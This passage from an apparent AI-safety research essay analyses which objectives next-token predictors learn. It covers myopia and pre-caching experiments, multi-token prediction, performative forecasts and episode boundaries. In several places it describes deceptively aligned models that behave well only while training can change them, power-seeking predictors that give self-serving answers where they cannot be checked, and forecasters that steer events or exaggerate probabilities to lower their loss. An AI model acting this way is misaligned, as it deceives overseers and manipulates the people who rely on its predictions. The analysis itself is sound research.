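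A predictor with a fixed physical camera excludes such sources from its hypotheses. Its camera is something like "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022", and it outputs what that camera would most likely show next. Its hypotheses may differ on details, such as how the filtering worked, but they all concern physical ways of collecting data in the actual world. We can't tell from the experiment with hidden Markov models which of these two kinds of predictor a language model is, because both would infer from the context what sort of machine was emitting the letters.

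### The correct next token when there is no training set

In training, the correct next token is the one in the corpus. When someone types a new question into a finished model, no such token exists, so "minimise the loss" no longer determines an answer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore describe the present-loss agent's camera as the contents of the training set "conditional on being in training". The agent acts as if the prompt came up in training and predicts what followed it there, even when everything suggests that training is over.

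That supposition can take more than one form. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting. The model closed a quotation mark and continued with the technical details of a code notebook, as though the request were text stored in a file. This is a reasonable guess if the text comes from a web document, but in a chat the natural continuation is a poem. Hubinger and colleagues raise another possibility, that the model predicts what the user would have typed next in a longer prompt.

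Dates cause a similar problem. If the camera stops in 2022, a page dated 2050 can only be fiction or a mistake. If the camera covers whatever those websites will ever publish, predicting the page requires a real forecast. In 2023 Hubinger and colleagues asked a version of GPT-3.5 whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often accepted an article with an earlier date but rejected the same article when it was dated after 2022. But it could also reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100, so they concluded only tentatively that the model treated text about the future as fiction. The model had also been fine-tuned and is now very old.

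### Three ways to serve the training goal

Even if we know what goal a model's outputs serve during training, we may not know how that goal is stored. Evan Hubinger's 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* distinguishes three possibilities, using an analogy he credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. Imagine that God wants people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he already has God's values. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible commands, so he studies it to find out what that is. Blaise Pascal has other interests, but follows it because he doesn't want to go to hell.

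Hubinger calls the corresponding models internally aligned, corrigibly aligned and deceptively aligned. In an internally aligned predictor, training would have written into the weights the goal of predicting what the camera records. A corrigibly aligned predictor has only a pointer to its goal, something like "do what this training process scores", and uses its knowledge of the world to work out that this means predicting text. A deceptively aligned predictor has some other goal, and works out that predicting text will preserve that goal until later.

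Models with any of the three objectives can behave identically in training, but they should react differently to new information. Suppose a model comes to believe, wrongly, that its training now rewards cheerful text. If the goal of prediction is in its weights, its behavior won't change. A model with a pointer would start writing cheerfully, and so would a deceptive one as long as it thought training could still change it. If both then learned that training had ended for good, the deceptive model would no longer have a reason to pretend.

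Pointers can also point at the wrong thing. Hubinger's example is a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, which is usually its mother but might be a farmer. A predictor's pointer might likewise pick out "the text in this corpus" or "whatever the engineers reward", which stop being the same target once fine-tuning begins.

The present-loss agent, the general inductor and the fixed predictor could each have their goal in the weights or reach it by a pointer, and Hubinger and colleagues note that a deceptive agent's real goal could be stored in either way too. They argue that deception is the main way for an agent that doesn't value prediction to predict well, because otherwise its own goal would sometimes lead it to predict worse. This argument again leaves out proxies that never conflict with accuracy on the training data. In his talk, Hubinger thought it unlikely that training would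 write a complicated goal into the weights correctly, but he said "just predict the world" might be simple enough. How simple that goal is depends on how many bits it takes to describe the camera.

### Where the five objectives part ways

The table compares the five objectives in four situations. It assumes that every system models the world equally well, so the differences come only from how each system uses that knowledge.

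| Objective | Ordinary training text | Text the model itself wrote | A question whose answer affects the outcome | A counterfactual nobody can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise present loss | Matches the data | Continues it as a training document would continue | Ignores its effect if it takes the training text as already fixed; otherwise gives the answer that will score best once people react | Gives what a training document with that premise would contain |
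| Maximise long-run accuracy | Matches the data | Steers towards text that is easy to predict | Gives the answer that makes later questions easiest | Answers with later questions in mind, since this one brings no score |
| Gain power | Matches the data, to avoid being changed | Continues it in whatever way helps its goal | Gives the answer whose effects help its goal | Gives whatever answer helps its goal, with little risk of exposure |
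| General inductor | Matches the data | Gives more weight to sources in which an AI is the writer | Averages over sources, including some in which its answer has an effect | Gives more weight to strange sources, such as simulations |
| Fixed physical camera | Matches the data | Predicts how a page with this text would go on | Predicts what the camera would show; if the camera covers only the past, there is no effect to consider | Predicts what the camera would show if the premise were true |

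On ordinary training text, all five objectives lead to the same probabilities. The corpus is already written, so no prediction can make the next page easier to predict, and the long-run agent has no reason to sacrifice accuracy. The power-seeking agent has a reason to predict as well as it can.

Text that the model wrote itself is a common case, because a chat assistant adds each token it produces to its own input. Hubinger and colleagues point out that when a model predicts its own output, any prediction is correct as long as the model then acts on it. A long-run agent could therefore achieve almost no loss by writing the same word forever. A fixed predictor would instead continue the text as if it came from a website.

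*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides some evidence on this column. It measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it is nearly sure of the next one. It tested OLMo-3, an open model with 32 billion parameters, at four stages of training. After pretraining alone, the model was essentially no more certain when reading its own text than when reading other models' text. After the first stage of fine-tuning, it was more certain when reading its own text, but only in the assistant's part of a conversation. Later stages extended this entropy gap to other formats. Across several families of fine-tuned models, the gap was almost absent at about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats at about 70 billion.

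So the pretrained model treated its own text much like anyone else's, as the present-loss agent and the fixed predictor would. This is mild evidence against a long-run agent that exploits its own output, but such an agent would have to recognise its own writing, and perhaps the model couldn't. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies, which found mixed results on whether models can do this. The gap after fine-tuning doesn't prove that the model has a new goal. G. and Lindsey found that even a pretrained model grows more certain after a run of unsurprising tokens, and fine-tuning may just have strengthened that tendency.

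*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) gives a simple example of a forecast that affects its own outcome. A forecaster publishes a probability F that there will be many Covid infections. If F is above one half, officials impose social distancing and infections stay low. Otherwise they do nothing and infections are high. So no value of F is correct.

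The objectives still lead to different answers. Suppose that 90% of past outbreaks led to many infections. A consequence-blind predictor, which ignores the effects of its answer, gives 0.9. Officials act, infections stay low, and its loss is −ln 0.1 = 2.303. An agent that minimises its loss by taking the officials' reaction into account gives 0.5. Nobody acts, infections are high, and its loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.693, the lowest it can get. An answer of 0.51 would have kept infections low at a loss of 0.713, so this agent allows high infections to reduce its loss by 0.02 nats. A long-run agent would compare the two futures by how predictable they are, and a power-seeking agent by how useful they are to it. A general inductor or a fixed predictor doesn't choose between answers like this. But if its camera extends into the future, it needs a probability for an event that depends on that same probability,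 and here no consistent value exists.

Pretraining doesn't settle which of these a model would do. Its predictions never changed the text in the corpus, so training neither rewarded nor penalised considering their effects. According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), a model could start taking these effects into account if it learned to search for the prediction with the best expected score, or if it learned only from historical data and generalised to doing so once it knew it could influence events.

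Counterfactuals matter because Hubinger and colleagues hope to ask predictors, for instance, what researchers would write if they had solved a hard problem. In 2023 they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it wrote that unfortunately there is no single solution. When they presented the title as a technical report from ARC, a research group, it wrote that the report "presents a full solution". Both answers look like guesses about what such a document would contain, which fits both the present-loss agent and the fixed predictor. We can't tell from either answer whether the model was giving its best attempt at a solution.

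A question like this has no real document to compare the answer with, so a power-seeking agent could write whatever served its goal. Hubinger and colleagues suggest checking whether the imagined events unfold plausibly. They put little trust in spot checks, because a deceptive agent might recognise them, or might gamble that nobody will check the one answer that matters.

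## How far ahead next-token training makes a model look

Next-token training looks short-sighted, since each prediction gets a score for a single token. But a model can be short-sighted, or myopic, in more than one way. The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes a model that never thinks about the future from one that does think about it but places no value on how accurate its later predictions will be. (It also discusses consequence-blindness, which is a separate matter.)

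An inner optimizer that works out how a chess game will continue only to predict the next move aims at one correct token. If it makes the next prediction slightly worse to improve a prediction forty tokens later, it has a broader aim, though that aim is still accuracy.

### Thinking ahead to predict one token

In Hanna and Ameisen's sentence about financial records, "an" has to agree with "accountant", so looking ahead to the noun can reduce the loss on the article. Suppose that "an" follows in 20% of sentences of this general shape, but in 90% of cases here. A model that uses only the general frequency has an average loss of 0.9 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 0.223 = 1.471 nats. A model that first works out the noun can give "an" a probability of 0.9, which lowers its average loss to 0.325 nats. The entire reduction comes from predicting the current token, so training would favor this look-ahead even if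 the loss never included the prediction of "accountant".

Chess transcripts work the same way, since a strong player's next move depends on the replies the player expects.

Models don't always learn to look ahead, even when it would help. Hanna and Ameisen gave Qwen-3 models the text "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is" because the answer is one. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the answer and still write "there are 1 dog". So a network needs to compute the later word and also have a link from it back to the word before. In the larger model this link seems to be a real mechanism, because boosting the "accountant" features had much less effect when the researchers froze all the other features. The noun therefore works partly through separate features that favour "a" or "an". Hanna and Ameisen suggest that links like this are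 hard to build.

How far a model looks ahead also depends on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on several kinds of data. They compressed a network's activity over the prompt into a short code, did the same for the activity behind each later token, and measured how much information the first code gave about each later one. With sentences from an artificial grammar, which depend mostly on local rules, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting value within ten tokens. When the task was to find a route through a graph, the information didn't fall steadily. On short routes, the prompt activity carried more information about the second intermediate stop than about the first, as if the network had worked backwards from the goal.

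A model that aimed only to get the next token right would show the same pattern, because reliably picking the first step of a route requires checking that it leads to the goal, while the next word in a sentence rarely depends on one ten words later. Finding that a model thinks far ahead is therefore not evidence that it values anything that distant. The measure is also a correlation, so it can't show that the network used the information.

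### How later errors train earlier computation

Whether training rewards later accuracy depends on the transformer's design. The network computes activations at each position in a text, and attention makes them available at later positions. The activations computed at position 5 therefore affect the prediction made there and, through attention, the predictions at positions 6, 7 and beyond.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, derive what this does to the gradient. Pretend that each position i has its own copy of the weights, θᵢ, and let ℓⱼ be the loss on the prediction made at position j. Attention only looks backwards, so ℓⱼ depends on the copies θ₁ to θⱼ and on no later ones. The total loss over n positions is

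ℓ = ℓ₁(θ₁) + ℓ₂(θ₁, θ₂) + … + ℓₙ(θ₁, …, θₙ).

A change to θᵢ can change every ℓⱼ with j ≥ i. In a real transformer all the copies are the same weights, θ, so by the chain rule the gradient for θ is the sum of the gradients for the copies:

∇ℓ = Σᵢ₌₁ⁿ Σⱼ₌ᵢⁿ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

With three positions, the sum has six terms. The three terms where i equals j adjust the work at a position to improve the prediction made there. The other three, ∂ℓ₂/∂θ₁, ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₁ and ∂ℓ₃/∂θ₂, adjust the work at an earlier position to improve a later prediction. With 64 positions, there are 64 same-position terms and 2,016 cross-position terms, but we can't infer much about their size from their number. Wu and colleagues found that in Pythia-410M, an open language model, the same-position part of the gradient was larger than the cross-position part throughout training.

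The sum gives the loss on the next token no more weight than the loss on any later one, so training will reduce accuracy on the next token if that improves accuracy on later tokens by more. A reader's comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* shows how this happens in a simple model where one shared part reads the input, a second part predicts the first token, and a third predicts the second. Only the shared part gets gradients from both predictions.

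Suppose the shared part can pass on only one of two facts. The first fact would cut the loss on the first token from 0.5 nats to 0.4, and the second would cut the loss on the second token from 1.0 to 0.4. Passing on the first fact gives a total loss of 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, and passing on the second gives 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Training on the total therefore favors the second fact, even though this makes the prediction of the first token worse than it could be. This trade-off would disappear if the shared part had enough capacity to pass on both facts.

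This trade happens entirely in the activations. It gives the model no incentive to steer the text towards something easier to predict, because the corpus is already written.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

Researchers can often read information about later tokens from a network's present activations, but this alone doesn't show that encoding it took anything away from the present prediction. Wu and colleagues offer two explanations. In pre-caching, the network computes something that helps only later predictions, not the present one. With breadcrumbs, it computes something because it helps the present prediction, and the result is also useful for later ones.

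It can be hard to tell which of these is happening. When a language model reads "The Eiffel Tower", it retrieves facts such as the tower's location. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* counts this as work for the future, because the next word is almost certainly "is". But the next words could be "in Paris", in which case the location helps immediately.

Wu and colleagues separated breadcrumbs from pre-caching by removing the cross-position terms from the gradient. Later positions could still read earlier activations, but their errors no longer adjusted the computation that produced those activations. A network trained this way, which they call myopic, can leave breadcrumbs, but training doesn't reward it for pre-caching. The myopia gap is how much higher its loss is than a normal network's. Wu and colleagues prove that myopic training leads to weights that are best for immediate prediction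 given a fixed past. The proof assumes a convex loss, which real networks don't have, so it supports the idea behind the method more than any particular result.

The gap could be small even if the normal network loses a lot of accuracy on present tokens, as long as it gains slightly more on later ones. To check for this, a second experiment trained a new network to make only the immediate prediction, while reading its past activations from a frozen copy of the normal network. If the new network does much better than the normal one, the normal one must have been giving up a lot of present accuracy.

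### A task that calls for preparation

Wu and colleagues first designed a task where preparing ahead should help. Each input is a random number xₙ and a coin flip that comes up heads with probability p. The correct output is xₙ on tails and, on heads, the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous inputs.

Computing sin(10xₙ) at position n doesn't help with the output there. But if the model does it at every position, then at a later position it only has to add up ten of the results. A two-layer transformer that hasn't computed the sines in advance has to compute all ten at once in its second layer, which is much harder.

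| p | Chance that a given sine is never needed | Loss with normal training | Loss without cross-position gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
| 1 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

These are Huber losses divided by p. Huber loss is a version of squared error that gives less weight to large errors. A model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26, so the myopic networks learned very little about the sines. At p = 0.3, the myopic network's loss was more than 300 times the normal network's.

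The top row is perhaps the most striking, because training taught the network to compute sines in advance even though it never uses about 90% of them. That is the chance, 0.99¹⁰, that none of the next ten coin flips comes up heads. Results from simple probes of the normal networks also fit the expected method. The probes found sin(10xₙ) after the first layer and the ten earlier sines only after the second.

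Multiplication gives a more natural example. Wu and colleagues trained networks of GPT-2's size to multiply numbers of up to five digits, writing each number either with exactly five digits or with extra zeros to make ten. The extra zeros are trivial to predict, so the network can use those positions to compute something else. With the extra zeros, normal networks improved, getting 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right, while myopic networks fell from 39% to 5%. Myopic training did not reward using the spare positions to help with later digits, and the longer input probably made the relevant digits harder to find.

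### How much ordinary text calls for it

The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 4.6 million passages, each cut to 64 tokens. The normal network reached a loss of 3.28 nats and the myopic one 3.40. A control given only the current token reached 5.33.

Access to earlier tokens therefore lowered the normal network's loss by 2.05 nats. The myopic network got 1.93 nats of that improvement, or 94%, from breadcrumbs alone. The remaining 0.12 nats are the myopia gap. On a long sample from books, the myopic network predicted better than the normal one at the start of each passage, where there are few earlier tokens to use, but quickly fell behind.

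The network that made only immediate predictions, using the normal network's past activations, reached a loss of 3.26. So the normal network was about 0.02 nats worse at predicting the next token because it also computed information useful for later ones. This may be an underestimate, since the measure calls for the best possible network in that role and training may not have found it. Even so, the effect in GPT-2 seems very small.

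Larger models seem to rely more on pre-caching. Wu and colleagues compared Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million upwards. Researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture had earlier seen the same trend in informal runs but published no figures.

The Pythia result is weaker evidence than the GPT-2 result. Wu and colleagues didn't have enough data to train the larger models from scratch, so they started from the published weights, which came from training with normal gradients. The measured gap would be too small if the myopic models kept some of the old pre-caching, or too large if they spent much of their training adapting to being without it. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, and a model reading a whole book has far more later text to prepare for.

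### A third source of features that seem useless now

Besides pre-caching and breadcrumbs, a feature can arise through what Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) call circuit sharing in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so if training strengthens a feature because it helps at position 30, the network will tend to compute it at position 5 too. It may do so even if the feature doesn't help with the prediction at position 5 and no later position uses the value computed there.

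One study split the gradient for an activation into three parts. The direct part comes from the next prediction at the same position, the pre-cached part from later predictions that use the activation, and the shared part from every path that bypasses it. The study then retrained small networks with the same random seed and data order, and added up how far each part pushed the network towards the features it ended up with.

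One of their tests used Othello. A network trained to predict legal moves represents, to some extent, even squares that don't affect which moves are legal next. Direct gradients made no detectable contribution to those features, with a 95% interval from −4.7 to 2.7, compared with 0.6 to 3.1 for pre-caching and 2.9 to 9.9 for circuit sharing. So the network learned these features mostly through circuit sharing, because it needed them at other times, and partly through pre-caching. Without a direct contribution it also learned them less well, which helps explain why Vafa and colleagues found that such networks tend to generalise according to which next moves are legal.

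Rofin and colleagues also trained tiny language models on children's stories. Normal training gave a loss of 2.53, and myopic training gave 3.29. This gap of 0.76 nats is more than six times the gap for GPT-2, which is surprising if pre-caching matters more in larger models.

Part of the explanation may be that the two teams cut the gradient in different places. Attention reads earlier activations through weights that turn them into "keys" and "values". Wu and colleagues let later errors train those weights, but Rofin and colleagues blocked that too. Their myopic models may therefore have been worse at using earlier activations, in addition to preparing less for later tokens. Simple grammatical features were almost unaffected by the cut. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracks how far into the story the model is.

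Rofin and colleagues couldn't retrain Gemma 2, a language model with 2 billion parameters, so they removed its features one at a time. For each feature, they calculated the ratio of its effect on later predictions to its effect on the next-token prediction. Features with unusually high or low ratios were often related to code or other formal text. The researchers also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places further ahead from the current activations. The features that mattered most for later predictions contributed less to this map than features that mattered mainly for the next token.

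Rofin and colleagues call this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. It is good evidence that upcoming tokens can be read from activations mainly because neighbouring tokens need similar features, but weaker evidence that Gemma does little pre-caching, because a model can prepare intermediate results that don't resemble any future token. In the sine task, for example, the network computed sin(10xₙ) in advance, and that value alone is little help in predicting any later answer. A map from activations to future tokens would miss most such results. None of these experiments measures the myopia gap in a model larger than Pythia 2.8B, so we don't know whether the gap keeps growing beyond that size.

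### Training on several future tokens at once

Many developers now reward look-ahead explicitly, through multi-token prediction. At each position, extra output heads predict tokens beyond the next one. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, gives the usual loss as

L = L_next + (λ/K) Σₖ₌₁ᴷ L⁽ᵏ⁾,

where K is the number of extra heads, L⁽ᵏ⁾ is the loss on the token k places after the next one, and λ sets how much the extra predictions count. DeepSeek-V3 and V4, Nemotron 3, GLM-5 and Kimi K3 all use some version of it. The method can improve mathematics and coding, and it also speeds up writing, because the extra heads can draft several tokens for the model to check at once.

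Under the ordinary loss, later tokens influence the work at position t only when later positions read that work through attention, whereas the multi-token loss at position t includes the next K + 1 tokens. Removing the cross-position gradients would therefore no longer make the network myopic, since the same-position terms would still reward it for anticipating several tokens. However, the extra heads predict later tokens without seeing the ones in between, so they mainly reward information about what is coming, and do less to reward intermediate results that become useful only once more of the text has arrived.

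The extra predictions usually make a model somewhat less accurate on the next token. In Teoh's models with 1.2 billion parameters, three extra heads raised perplexity from 10.57 to 10.89, an increase in loss of about 0.03 nats. In models with 167 million parameters, the increase was about 0.05 nats. If limited capacity causes the increase, we would expect it to shrink as models grow, as it did here.

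But not all of the cost is a true trade between the present and the future. Let p be an extra head's probabilities for some later token, let q be the ordinary prediction the model makes for the same token just before it arrives, and let x be the actual token, written as a 1 for that token and 0 for all others. The error that the head passes back, before the output weights transform it, is

p − x = (p − q) + (q − x).

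The p − q part pulls the early guess towards the model's later, better-informed prediction. The q − x part is mostly noise, because even a perfect predictor can't determine which of several plausible words an author will choose. Teoh found that this noisy part made up about 80% of the multi-token gradient in the layers shared by all the heads, and that a step in its direction increased the next-token loss. Dropping it from those layers and the extra heads reduced perplexity to 10.74, which removed nearly half of the increase caused by multi-token training.

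*LightMTP* (Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues, 2026) also found that how much next-token prediction suffers when a model is trained to look further ahead depends heavily on the method. The paper defines anticipation cost as the increase in next-token loss divided by the gain in a simple probe's accuracy at predicting later tokens from the model's activations. Its method, also called LightMTP, trains a model to predict its own later activations instead of the later tokens themselves. The standard version predicts four tokens ahead. At about 1.4 billion parameters, it matched ordinary training on next-token prediction, with a perplexity per byte of 1.683 for both, while DeepSeek's method did worse, at 1.762. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target, ordinary training solved 46.4% of problems with new targets. The best version of LightMTP solved 56.7%,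 and the best method that predicts later tokens solved 58.9%.

Better planning scores don't necessarily mean that a model plans differently. In route-finding experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, multi-token training raised accuracy on six-stop routes from 60% to 85% compared with ordinary training, but lowered it on four-stop routes from 92% to 88%. Across all their tasks, they found no consistent difference in how far ahead the two kinds of network planned internally.

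### What an inner optimizer would value

Pre-caching doesn't require an inner optimizer. The network in the sine task computes sin(10xₙ) every time, whether or not anything will use the result. Gradient descent fixed this behavior during training, so the network doesn't need to evaluate whether the computation is worthwhile. Pre-caching in a language model is therefore poor evidence that the model contains a search.

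It is better evidence about which aims training would favour in a search that did exist. Suppose a search inside the network decides which facts to pass on to later positions. In the example with two facts, a search that counted only the next token would keep the first fact and end up with a total loss of 1.4, while one that counted both tokens would keep the second and get 0.9. Training favours the search with the lower total. The agent that transformer training rewards most is therefore closer to one that minimises the loss over the whole passage, accepting a slightly worse next prediction when this helps enough later. This differs slightly from the agent on Hubinger and colleagues' list that minimises its present loss.

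The sacrifices measured so far are small, about 0.02 nats in GPT-2, and it is not clear that they will grow. Larger models appear to gain more from preparing for later tokens, but they also have more capacity to do so without predicting the next token less accurately. An inner optimizer could value accuracy across the whole passage and seldom have to sacrifice accuracy on the next token.

The sum over j ends with the last token in the context window, the stretch of text that the model can attend to at once, and no term connects the activations in one window to the loss in another. Activations that prepared for the next document would use up capacity without lowering any loss they can affect. The cross-position gradient therefore supports an optimizer that aims to predict the current passage well, but it gives no extra support to one that aims to predict well over the next year. Training could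 still produce the longer aim by accident, since an optimizer with that aim might behave the same way on a fixed corpus.

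## Episode boundaries and predictions that affect what is predicted

An optimizer that aims to predict a whole passage well could improve its predictions or make the text easier to predict. Ordinary pretraining rewards only better prediction, because people have already written the text and the model's outputs can't change it. A system is consequence-blind if it chooses its outputs without regard to their effects. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* argues that pretraining on human text is consequence-blind as a training goal. This can change when a model's outputs influence the data later used to score it, as some recent training methods allow.

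### Why steering earns nothing on fixed text

The small model from the reader's comment on that post also shows why steering earns nothing. Call its input x, its shared part f, its two predicting parts, or heads, g₁ and g₂, and their targets z₁ and z₂. Since g₂ also reads the true z₁, training minimises

ℓ(z₁, g₁(f(x))) + ℓ(z₂, g₂(f(x), z₁)).

Both terms depend on f, but the output of g₁ appears only in the first.

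Suppose that z₁ is 0 half of the time and 1 the other half. When z₁ is 0, z₂ is always 0, but when z₁ is 1, z₂ is hard to predict and adds 2 nats of loss. If g₁ gives each value a probability of 0.5, the total loss averages 0.693 + 1 = 1.693 nats. If g₁ instead gives 0 a probability of 0.9, as if to bring about the easier case, the average loss on z₁ rises to 1.204 nats. The average loss on z₂ stays at 1 nat because z₁ is still 1 in half of the examples, so trying to steer raises the total loss by 0.511 nats.

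Training also doesn't reward the head g₁ for encoding extra information for g₂. In the comment's example, z₁ is the tenth Fibonacci number, 55, and z₂ is the eleventh, 89, which g₂ is too small to compute from x. g₁ could help by outputting 55.0000000000034, which hides the ninth number, 34, in the decimals for g₂ to add to 55. But in training g₂ receives the true 55 instead of g₁'s output, so the extra digits don't help g₂, and they make g₁'s own prediction less accurate.

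Feeding g₁'s own output to g₂ would change this. Training still wouldn't reward g₁'s weights for helping g₂, because only the first loss updates them. But both losses update f's weights, so f could learn to make g₁ produce output that helps g₂. Whether training rewards influence therefore depends on which outputs feed back into the loss and which weights that loss updates.

Consequence-blindness restricts a model's reasons more than its behaviour. A consequence-blind model wouldn't gather resources or avoid being shut down in order to achieve another goal. But it would still predict the next step of a character who does these things, and someone could carry out that step. According to the post, a consequence-blind training goal also doesn't guarantee a consequence-blind model.

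### Three losses for a forecast that matters

When a bank judges an applicant likely to default, it charges more interest, which makes default more likely. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic et al., 2020) calls such predictions performative because they influence what they predict. Let θ be a model's weights, ℓ(z; θ) its loss on an example z, and D(θ) the distribution of examples that results when people use the model with those weights. Training could minimise any of three losses.

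On fixed data, drawn from some distribution D that the model never touched, the loss is

E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D.

If an earlier version of the model, with weights θₜ, has influenced the data, training can hold that influence constant:

E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

Here training varies θ but treats the data as given. Finally, training can optimize through the influence:

E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

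When a model's predictions affect what it is predicting, a change in its parameters θ alters both the predictions and the data, so the model can lower its loss by making the world easier to predict.

Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of an event, and people react to the announcement. If the announced probability is above 0.5, their reaction makes the event 99% likely. Otherwise the event is 40% likely. Two forecasts, 0.99 and 0.4, match the probability that results from announcing them. Announcing 0.99 has an average log loss of −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 = 0.056 nats, and announcing 0.4 has an average log loss of −0.4 ln 0.4 − 0.6 ln 0.6 = 0.673 nats.

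A model trained on records from before anyone announced forecasts, when the event happened 40% of the time, gives 0.4. If the forecast's influence is held constant during training, the result depends on where the model starts. A model that announces 0.3 sees the event happen 40% of the time, retrains to 0.4 and stays there, while one that announces 0.6 retrains to 0.99. Training doesn't compare these two honest forecasts, 0.4 and 0.99, in either case. Only a system that counts its own influence compares their expected log losses, 0.673 and 0.056, and prefers to announce 0.99, which makes the event almost certain, whether it is a good harvest or a war.

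Perdomo and colleagues call the repeated retraining in the second case repeated risk minimization. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the same cycle, in which developers optimize a model and the data shift once people use it. The 2020 paper proves that the cycle converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (roughly, curved like a bowl) and the data don't change too much when the weights change. Otherwise it may never converge. In the Covid example, where a high forecast keeps infections low and a low one lets them rise, a model retrained after each outbreak would alternate between high and low forecasts forever.

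A forecaster that counts its influence may also stop being honest. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that announces the probability p of a bank run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true probability becomes

r(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

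The honest forecasts are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeated retraining moves any forecast below 0.6 to 0.1 and any forecast above 0.6 to 0.9. Under the logarithmic loss, though, a forecaster that takes its influence into account does best by announcing about 0.97, which makes a bank run likely but still overstates its probability, which is about 94%. Its average loss is then 0.25 nats, compared with 0.33 for an honest forecast of 0.1 or 0.9.

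The slope of the loss shows where the exaggeration comes from:

(p − r(p)) / (p(1 − p)) − r′(p) ln(p / (1 − p)).

The first term is zero when the forecast is honest. The second comes from the forecast's influence on the event, and is zero only if p is 0.5 or a small change in the announcement has no effect. When announcing a higher probability makes the event more likely, the second term means that moving an honest forecast slightly towards certainty improves the expected score. (In the example with a threshold of 0.5, small changes have no effect around either honest forecast, so this incentive is absent.) Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about the influence, the best-scoring forecast is almost never an honest one. A different scoring rule can make the problem arbitrarily small for yes-or-no events, but not for three or more outcomes. A language model chooses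 among many thousands of tokens.

A good track record wouldn't reveal this kind of steering. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can shape its data while its predictions remain computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes.

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a question-answering system that lacks the incentive to steer. Their counterfactual oracle chooses its answer as if nobody would read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism. A subsystem occasionally hides the answer from the users, and the oracle always gives the answer that best predicts what would happen if it were hidden. If the event above is 40% likely when nobody sees a forecast, the oracle outputs 0.4. This works well for questions about dangers, since people want a warning that they can make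 false by acting on it. Pretraining on old text has a similar effect without the need to hide answers, because the text's writers could not have read the model's predictions.

### What counts as an episode

A model's influence on the world can shape its weights only if the effects of that influence affect training before it ends. An episode is the stretch of time over which training rewards or penalises a model for the consequences of its outputs. Carlsmith (2023), in *Two concepts of an "episode"*, calls this the incentivized episode and contrasts it with the intuitive episode, a natural-looking unit that the designer has in mind, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

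If training runs from 1 January to 1 July, the incentivized episode can't be longer than six months, because no update depended on anything that happened later. It can be much shorter, but it can also be longer than the designer thinks. For example, a designer who treated each token as an episode would overlook the cross-position gradients, although these pass only through the model's activations, not through the outside world.

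Suppose each day an agent can either take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. Over 100 days, always taking earns 100 points and always giving earns 990. A designer who treats each day as an episode might expect the agent to learn to take. If the training method leads it to give instead, the incentivized episode is longer than a day.

A model may also come to want things that happen after the episode ends. In Carlsmith's example, training rewards a model for collecting gold coins in ten-minute windows. The model could learn to want as many coins as possible over all time and score just as well. His report *Scheming AIs* (2023) calls such aims beyond-episode goals.

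Carlsmith admits that the episode boundary is hard to define precisely. A longer-term goal might earn more reward within the ten minutes if it were simpler and left more capacity for finding coins. A supervisor might also reward a model today for decisions that seem likely to raise profits in ten years. The model would then learn to pursue effects that haven't happened yet, and Carlsmith chooses not to count predicted effects as part of the episode. One reader replied that the concept is confused, because it rules out by definition something that we should only expect to be rare. That complaint is fair for rewards based on forecasts, but the distinction still helps with ordinary pretraining, where one can check directly what each update depended on.

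### Two tests of learning algorithms

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested whether different training methods teach a system to change its own data. They built two simple environments, which they call unit tests, where a learner could do better in the long run by giving up something now. A learner passes if it ignores this opportunity.

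In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for y₂, the variance of y₁ drops to zero on the next step, which makes y₁ perfectly predictable. Suppose both variances are normally 1. Predicting 0 for both numbers gives a squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per step, while always predicting 0.51 for y₂ gives 0 + 1.26 = 1.26. So the learner can lower its average error by predicting y₂ less accurately.

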